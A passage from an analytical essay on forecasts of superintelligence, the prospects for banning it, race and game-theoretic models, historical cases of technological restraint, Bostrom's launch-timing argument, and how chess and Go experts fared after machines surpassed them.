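The writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the best-known forecasts are far too aggressive. He compared the horizons that METR's trend implies for particular models with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gap was wider for the strongest models of September 2026. He put their implied horizon at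 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

One weakness of Naam's comparison is that he inferred the horizons from a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure them directly. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the jobs people give an agent can't be done as described, even a perfect worker would barely reach 80%.

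The gap is much smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents nearly reach that rate on tasks of two to four hours, while the best result on METR's new tasks is 27 hours. That is roughly a tenfold difference, or a year of progress at METR's rate. If performance at work improves as fast as performance on tests, forecasts based on the tests would be only about a year early. Naam thinks performance at work is improving more slowly. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Five months is too short to establish a trend, but his disagreement with the forecasters depends more on that growth rate than on the present gap.

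Reliability also matters more in long projects. If a project has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of going well, all ten will go well only 35% of the time unless someone notices and corrects the mistakes. People running a project do this constantly, and a 27-hour task tests that ability less than a two-year project would.

Other evidence suggests that agents are more useful at work than their failure rates imply. A tool that fails half the time can still save hours if its user can quickly spot the failures. METR tried to repeat a controlled trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, but the method had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to speed up the work. METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its data showed.

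### What people expected before the current models

The earliest precise date came from the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. Fisher and Severini recount that by 1909 he was predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly about computers, and expects humans and machines to merge their intelligence in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but says that another always takes over. This makes his law hard to refute, since he can treat any slowdown as one technology leveling off before the next takes over.

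Surveys of specialists seem a safer guide than one person's theory. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years.

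In the largest survey of this kind, the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

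The date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Perhaps people read "occupation", pictured a particular surgeon or teacher, and thought of everything that would be hard to replace. But the respondents can't have had a settled view that both questions were measuring. The date for tasks had also moved from 2060 to 2047 since a similar survey a year earlier.

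### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters have tried to make predictions that can be checked within months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that models could have reached an eight-hour time horizon by then, but none was close. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, if METR's central estimate is right. Horizons were doubling every 135 days at the time of his post, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer run. The November 2026 figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

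Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to grade even a simple prediction. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave it only a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered that forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's best figure in November was 27 hours, quite close to her original guess. The comparison is only rough because the tasks had changed. The new ones are harder, and the same models might have scored higher on the old set.

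One forecast of how well models answer without writing out their reasoning was clearly too slow. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that their time horizon on such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a model released in 2026 probably already manages 15 to 40 minutes.

The most influential forecast of the period was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but each thought a later date more likely than not. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the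 scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The group's dates then moved back and forth as evidence came in. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An AI company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because of new measurements and partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks lasting three years, and he shortened the task length to one year.

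In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecast dates. They acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Three months later they expected much faster progress. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds that this would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would come close to Bostrom's definition, though he requires the machine to be *much* better.

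The biggest influence on them was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. They inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

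Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several calculations, most of which point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the calculations start from figures about one company, Anthropic, that outsiders can't fully check. If Anthropic's speed-up is smaller than those figures suggest, or temporary, several of the estimates will be wrong together.

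The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" on schedule and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, OpenAI could hit its intern target even though its agents, working alone, still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks reported in November.

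### How much weight a date deserves

Forecasters looking decades ahead have often predicted dates that were too early. Adams's date has passed, and so has the twentieth century, when I. J. Good guessed an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear. Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033 and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 could still prove right. Forecasts about the next year or two have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than was measured, while several forecasts made during 2026 were within months shown to be too slow.

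Some recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, so 2027 and 2028 shouldn't be dismissed, but those errors give little reason to trust either year. A group whose central estimate can move by more than a year in three months does not know the date to within a year, however careful its calculations. Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements come partly from people's views of history, such as whether they expect fast growth to continue or level off, and that more technical knowledge won't necessarily resolve them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed part of his concern about AI to being "mildly depressed".

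Forecast dates are also more credible for some abilities than for others. Programming and mathematics have long runs of data, so it is reasonable to expect machines to beat nearly all experts at checkable work in those fields within a few years. Judgement has no comparable trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects one to remain hard to establish. Because judgement is a large part of superintelligence, anyone who names a year for superintelligence is partly guessing. The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much.

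## Could people choose not to build it?

A decision not to build superintelligence would invalidate every date in those forecasts. David Chalmers listed such a decision as one of his defeaters, and Bostrom's completion conjecture allows for one. Many people who accept that superintelligence is technically possible still doubt that anyone could make the decision hold.

### Why stopping looks so hard

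A company that stops improving its models can expect to lose customers, investors and staff to competitors that continue, and a government that stops may fall behind in weapons and intelligence work. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that the research also has no natural stopping point.

People resist temptations like these all the time, but it is harder to deal with a rival who carries on. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the objections she had heard to slowing AI work. One, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that campaigners would have the most influence in the United States and over companies that already care about safety, so their success would hand the lead to someone more reckless. Another is that a worldwide agreement seems out of reach because some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.

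Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes the same pessimism in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The argument is that a country that held back alone would give up too great an advantage, while a joint ban would have to be negotiated, monitored and enforced for a technology that changes fast and has both civilian and military uses.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make developers careless. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance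 of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's ability is somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. If both set their safety at 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the team gains 0.008. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the other team can make the same calculation. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of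 0.5. The race then ends in disaster half the time, which neither team wanted.

In general, teams that know nothing about ability settle on a safety level of

µ ÷ (e × n),

where µ is the highest possible ability, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. If this comes to 1 or more, they choose complete safety. With µ set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
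|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In a race to build superintelligence, a disaster is more likely when there are more rivals or more hostility between them. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' abilities. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions, and so does a team that knows it is weak.

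This doesn't necessarily count against letting rivals inspect each other, because inspectors would be checking a rival's precautions, which is different from learning its ability. In the race between the two hostile teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of those wins are disasters. If both kept to complete safety, each would get 0.5. Trust alone might not hold them to that, since a team that secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82 would raise its own payoff to about 0.54. But if the other team could see the cut in time and resume the race, the cheating team would risk falling to 0.25 to gain an extra 0.04.

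Armstrong and colleagues did not model inspections, but they suggested that trust and joint projects could help teams agree to leave the race. Their model gives no team the option of not building, so it shows how a race becomes dangerous once it is under way, but not whether anyone has to enter it.

### When holding back pays

Grace includes the option of holding back. In one of her games, two players each have ten units of wealth at stake, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, unless the machine destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. If the chance of destruction is 50% whenever anyone builds, the average payoffs to the first player are:

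| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **First player builds** | −1 | −6 |

The first player does best by copying the rival. Neither player has a reason to change course if both hold back or if both build, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

The result also depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. Below 45%, a player should build whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, a player should never build, even if the rival does. Between 45% and 90%, a player does best by copying the rival. Verification helps most in this range, because each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Grace made up the stakes, so the exact thresholds mean little.

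Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, believe the risk is close to 100%. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book, argues that a government which understood the danger would have no incentive to rush ahead and would help enforce a treaty because it feared for its own survival. That follows if the government shares their estimate, but one that put the risk at 10% would still want to build superintelligence, and inspecting its rivals' data centres would not change its mind. Any treaty would therefore depend on governments reaching similar views of the danger, which is probably harder than checking how many chips each one has.

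Speeding up can be a mistake even against a rival who is racing. In a larger model by Grace, a player divides its effort between speed and safety while its rival puts everything into speed. Half of the player's safety work also benefits the rival. With the numbers she chose, including a 7% chance that an unsafe AI causes doom, the player should spend all its effort on safety and let the rival win, because making the likely winner safer is worth more to the player than a chance of finishing first.

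### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She also gives examples of deliberate restraint. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

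Five better-known cases show how varied the reasons for restraint can be.

Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but no one has credibly reported a cloned human baby since. Many countries have banned human cloning, though there is no binding worldwide treaty. Grace considers this restraint notable because countries that cloned or genetically modified people might become more competitive. But demand was small, most people found the idea repellent, and the method was crude, with Dolly the only lamb from 277 attempts. A government that cloned people for their talent would also have had to wait twenty years for them to grow up.

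Restraint on heritable gene editing has failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The work needs clinics, trained staff and willing parents, so authorities have several ways to find out about it, and a scientist who announces a result risks punishment.

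**Biological weapons.** The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. Other countries gave the weapons up more readily, partly because germs are hard to aim and can spread back to the attacker. The ban held best among governments that saw little to gain from the weapons, but it did not stop one that wanted them and could hide the work.

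Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 US regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic from the 1970s until 2003 but burned too much fuel to be a commercial success. The restrictions mattered, but they were easier to keep because supersonic airliners made so little money. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

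Some countries have rejected nuclear power, and others regulate it so heavily that new plants cost too much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the loss at billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives. Voters and politicians can evidently turn down something valuable for decades. But one country's refusal did not bind the others, and France built dozens of reactors while its neighbours hesitated.

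The nuclear study belongs to a series of investigations by Jeffrey Heninger. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from it and two others, one on geoengineering and one on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, may be the closer precedent for superintelligence because opponents stopped it early. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it would be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even preliminary experiments.

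In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. He also disputes that rivals will always take over abandoned work, because they may not be able to go much faster if the leaders in a field slow down. For example, Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

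Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave up. The United States never built the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

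Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they rarely hear about the weapons that countries decided not to build. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries probably had more to do with it. His list includes projects that governments dropped because of cost, infighting or a lack of results. Those cases show that technical progress depends on many decisions, any of which can turn out differently. They are weaker evidence that people can give up a technology that works, makes money and improves every year.

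### How AI differs

Incentives are the greatest difference between AI and the technologies that countries have abandoned. Maas observes that countries found it easier to abandon a technology when it required a long development programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. Several companies compete to develop AI, and they sell each new model along the way. A ban aimed only at superintelligence might be easier to accept because it would let them keep selling present systems, but they would also keep the staff, chips and income to resume work on superintelligence at any time.

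AI development is easier to detect than work in a germ laboratory, which can fit inside an ordinary building. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. But a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the chips or to reliable records of their use. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) discusses the option of a short pause in which inspectors confirm that each side's biggest AI centres are idle. Idleness is easier to check than what a running computer is doing, but the pause would interrupt every ordinary service those centres provide.

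AI's dependence on scarce chips is the best reason to think a ban could work. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. Inspectors could track chips as they track enriched uranium, though chips would be harder to track because millions are already in ordinary commercial use.

Better software would also weaken this control. If training became twice as efficient every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Bostrom warns that a long pause might last until people could run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it. He also worries that progress in chips and algorithms during a pause could cause a sudden leap when the pause ended. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore ban research into better algorithms as well. People can do this research on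 a whiteboard, so it would be far harder to police than a data centre, but without a large computer they could not easily find out which ideas work.

### Can believing in inevitability make it true?

If Fisher and Severini are right that belief in inevitability speeds up the race, the belief may be partly self-fulfilling. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the scholars Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences" even if it is false.

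Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, makes the fullest case against the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Almost anything will happen if people wait long enough, so the claim means little without a time limit, such as ten years. Borretti complains that people move from "this will happen in the next million years" to "so we might as well build it now", which is like deciding to die today because everyone dies eventually.

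Borretti thinks superintelligence is not inevitable because so few people could build it. He asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Only the United States and China are in the race. By his count, two companies lead it, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move slightly ahead. His count leaves out Google, whose models are also among the strongest. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons would once have been easier to call inevitable, since Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them at some point and even North Korea built them.

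He then describes how the belief affects different people. Executives conclude that they must build superintelligence first and build it well. Security officials conclude that they must beat China. Researchers who worry about safety look for ways to make superintelligence go well and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Borretti argues that some of their problems may have no solution, but that someone who has ruled out stopping has to assume one exists.

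Grace's game shows how such a belief could be self-fulfilling. When the risk is in the middle range, a player who expects the rival to build will build, and the rival, seeing this, will build too. If both had expected restraint, both would have held back, and their expectations would have been just as correct. When the risk is low, however, the players build regardless of what they expect of each other, so changing their beliefs about inevitability would not change what they do.

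Borretti assumes the danger is high. He expects China to cooperate because neither government wants to destroy the world, but this also assumes that both believe superintelligence would destroy it. He describes how executives and officials think, but doesn't document any decision that changed because they believed superintelligence was inevitable. That belief has plausibly made the race faster, but nobody has measured by how much, and money and national rivalry would speed it up anyway.

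### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Recent events give each side some support. In October 2025 a group of public figures issued the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*). The signers included Prince Harry, Meghan and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to the references in *Superintelligence ban*, which suggests that opposition to superintelligence could draw on both left and right. Mindplex's article calls the proposal naive about geopolitics and about the need to defend against other people's technology. The statement did not immediately lead to a ban, and in June 2026 the founder of the campaign group ControlAI was still asking for one (Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International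 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*).

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). This is what we would expect from the race model. A company has the most to lose by stopping alone when its rivals are close behind, which is also when it is most likely to have to keep a promise to stop. Anthropic's decision doesn't show that a joint commitment would fail.

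Four months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). So a government can already block a leading model, at least within its own borders. But the withdrawal lasted nineteen days, and taking a model away from customers doesn't prevent its developer from training the next one.

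In September, OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Competition had not made the company release everything it could. But the delay was short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and the tests slowed the sale of new models more than their development.

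Then, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would serve as artificial stopping points, which would answer Bostrom's point, but the companies would need a way to measure when they had reached one.

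The suggested measure was perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. If a model on average gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that the measure is incomplete and easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture.

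Kaplan's objections are serious, but they concern the choice of measure, and a better one might resolve them. It matters that two leading rivals were discussing shared limits in public, because a race model in which the teams don't communicate leaves this out. But they had agreed on nothing binding, and a limit that covered only American companies would not address the question of China.

### Bostrom's case for going ahead

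In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, assuming that they can choose. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He points out that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, and that about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching gives a longer expected life when

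(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. On this reckoning, even a 90% risk would be worth taking, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140.

This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%, because 40 is two-thirds of 60. In the calculation, a person's thousandth year is also worth as much as the fiftieth. Bostrom acknowledges that most people may value later years less, and allows for this in later versions of the model.

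People could also wait to build superintelligence until it is safer, rather than building it now or never. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay, but at first each year cuts the risk of disaster by about five percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best delay is only about eight months. An early launch is also better in many cases where safety research is very slow, because people would die waiting for little improvement.

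Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they are able to build superintelligence, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects moderate progress on safety while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once they have the system itself, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that.

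This pause would be difficult because it would come just when a race is most intense. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which limits how long anyone could wait. A government could impose a longer pause, though an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. An international ban could prevent that, but Bostrom fears that it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He also warns that pausing too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another pause. For these reasons, he says, his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

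The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking about AI, attacks the paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that it counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number who might live in the future. He also thinks it is wrong about what living people want, because most would not accept a large chance of everyone dying in return for a very long life, and many care about future generations for their own sake.

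In Bostrom's defence, he chose this limit openly. His subtitle refers to "existing people", and he leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. Häggström anticipates this defence and finds it too convenient, because policymakers may adopt the conclusion and ignore the condition attached to it. Much of the result does depend on the limit. Once future generations count, extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of everyone now on Earth, and Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Cures for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would also favour waiting, even for people alive today. Bostrom writes that a delay of fifty years might make sense if people became confident that such cures would arrive within five years.

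Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons ask patients for consent before operating, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone. Häggström accepts that waiting for all eight billion people to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they launch it.

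## What happens to human experts when machines overtake them?

If machines come to outthink people in practically every field, most experts will be in the position chess players have been in since the late 1990s. Chess and Go have the longest records of what people did next, and medicine and teaching now have shorter ones. These records show whether people keep improving after a machine passes them, whether they can still contribute, and whether they lose skills. They are imperfect guides, because a chess program is superhuman at only one thing.

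### Chess after Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by only 3½ games to 2½, and the best players could still match programs for several more years. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 ended in ties. In 2005 the supercomputer Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½, and in 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Nobody has staged a major match of this kind since.

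Kasparov responded to his defeat by promoting a form of chess in which both players may consult a program during the game. In the first such match, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

Later tournaments allowed teams of any size and any number of programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at running the programs, comparing their suggestions, and knowing which positions needed a longer look. Around the same time Arno Nickel, a specialist in correspondence chess who could use programs of his own, played Hydra over many months. He won two games and drew the third.

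Teams of humans and chess programs once succeeded because the programs calculated short sequences of moves almost perfectly but misjudged long-term plans, so a person could tell roughly where to distrust them. In the early 2010s, teams could still finish ahead of programs playing alone. Within a few years, the programs' long-term judgement had improved so much that human corrections seldom helped. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

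People could improve on the best programs for about fifteen years after Deep Blue. Other fields may not get as long, since AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did then.

Human chess has flourished even though machines now play it better. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022. Professionals use programs to prepare, and spectators can see a program's evaluation of every move, so even beginners can tell when the champion has blundered. Far fewer people watch tournaments between programs than tournaments between humans.

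There have been costs. Organisers have to search players for hidden devices, and much of a professional's work now consists of memorising openings that a computer has checked. The Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Tour of 2025, which Magnus Carlsen won, avoided this by shuffling the pieces' starting positions. (Despite the name, its players had no computer help.)

The popularity of chess is poor evidence that people will still want most other kinds of human experts once machines overtake them. Chess fans want to see what people can do, so a stronger machine is no substitute. A patient with an unexplained fever mainly wants the right diagnosis, which could come from a machine.

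### Go players got better

Machines took nearly two decades longer to beat the best human players at Go than at chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one. Lee said the match made him question human creativity. He retired in 2019, partly because he felt AI had become unbeatable.

Professionals as a group reacted differently. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move they chose and after the move KataGo preferred. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, a move with a 52% chance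 of winning scored 97 if KataGo's move had a 55% chance.

Average scores barely changed for 66 years. After AlphaGo's victory, and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017, they rose sharply.

Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that it began to come earlier. Before 2016, these new moves scored on average about 0.6 points less than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, nearly closing the gap.

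Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the players' improvement, but not all of it. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. Players also got better after move 20, by which point 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. And they replied better when opponents strayed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

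The study uses KataGo to judge play, and players train with the same kind of program, so some of the gain could come from players adopting its style. But KataGo beats everyone, so its style is hard to separate from good play. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw AI play. The timing still makes AI the most likely cause, since little else in Go changed so abruptly.

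### Can experts learn what the machine knows?

Go players worked out most of this for themselves by studying the programs' moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas directly from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another AI system and it contained something that human games did not. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

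Four leading grandmasters tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it.

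Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one extra puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. There was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The experiment suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, though the researchers had filtered out ideas that another AI could not learn. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas no person could ever learn.

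The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspected that the players' old habits were responsible. A person who works alongside a better machine has the same difficulty knowing when to give up a familiar judgement.

### Does a person add anything to a better machine?

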